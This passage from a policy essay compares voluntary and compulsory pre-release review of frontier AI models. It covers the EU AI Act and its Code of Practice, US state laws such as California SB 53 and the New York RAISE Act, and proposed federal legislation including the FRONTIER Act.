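The small number of developers makes voluntary review easier for AI than it was for medicines. Officials can call every relevant chief executive, and launches are easy to notice. The consultation scheme for engineered crops has similar advantages, and developers seem to use it. But delay is riskier for AI developers, because a seed company that waits a few months for the FDA doesn't usually lose its market to a rival's product in that time.

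Developers often change models after release, which is a weakness of any system, voluntary or compulsory, that reviews each model only once. A developer can weaken a filter or connect an approved model to new tools without releasing anything outsiders would recognise as a new product. To catch such changes, a reviewer would have to return after significant ones or work inside the company.

A law would only partly constrain foreign developers. Congress could stop a Chinese company from selling an unreviewed model to American customers, but it would struggle to stop Americans from downloading one. The case for compulsory review is strongest for very capable open models, because officials can do almost nothing once a developer has published the weights.

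### Laws between a promise and a licence

The EU's AI Act imposes binding duties on developers of the most powerful models, including safety testing and incident reporting. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is one way for them to show that they comply. Signing the code is voluntary, and Manufacturing Business Technology's *AI Security Order Acknowledges Risks, But Stops Short of Regulating Industry* lists it among the world's largely voluntary measures, but a company that refuses to sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. As passed, the Act allowed the European Commission to fine these developers from August 2026.

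Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Mistral signed even though it never published the safety framework it had promised at Seoul. It may have signed because the code, unlike the Seoul promise, has a law behind it, although signing doesn't prove that a company follows the code.

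The safety chapter comes closer to pre-release review than any of the American state laws. Signatories must have independent evaluators test a model unless it resembles one already shown to be safe or they can't find qualified evaluators. They also send a safety report to the EU's AI Office around the time of release, but they don't need the office's approval to launch.

| Law | What developers must do | Outside review before each release? | Status in December 2026 |
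|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | Test models, reduce serious risks and report incidents | Usually, for companies that signed the safety chapter | Act binding, code optional |
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, and report serious incidents | No, disclosure only | In force |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Follow a framework for independent evaluation and audits | No, audit | Signed in September 2026 |
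| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | No, disclosure only | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Undergo safety audits | No, audit | Enacted |

The state laws could still help a voluntary review scheme. If a company must publish its safety tests, outsiders can more easily notice when it leaves some out. An incident report can also reveal a danger that reviewers missed.

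The future of state AI laws depends partly on Congress. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws, but Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC argues that neither a president nor an agency can cancel them (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Technology companies want one national standard. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objected to a federal proposal to stop states from acting for three years, a period he called "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

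The main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require independent audits and incident reports. It would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This power would extend further than a rule about releases because it would cover models used only inside the company. The Secretary would not need a judge's approval first, whereas Anthropic's draft requires it. In September, senators discussed a similar power to block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Neither plan would necessarily make every developer submit its models before release.

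The bill's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it to preempt only weaker state laws, but her Republican partner had not agreed to the changes by the end of November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. Trump can still veto a bill, and Democrats would need about 30 House Republicans and 11 more senators to override him.
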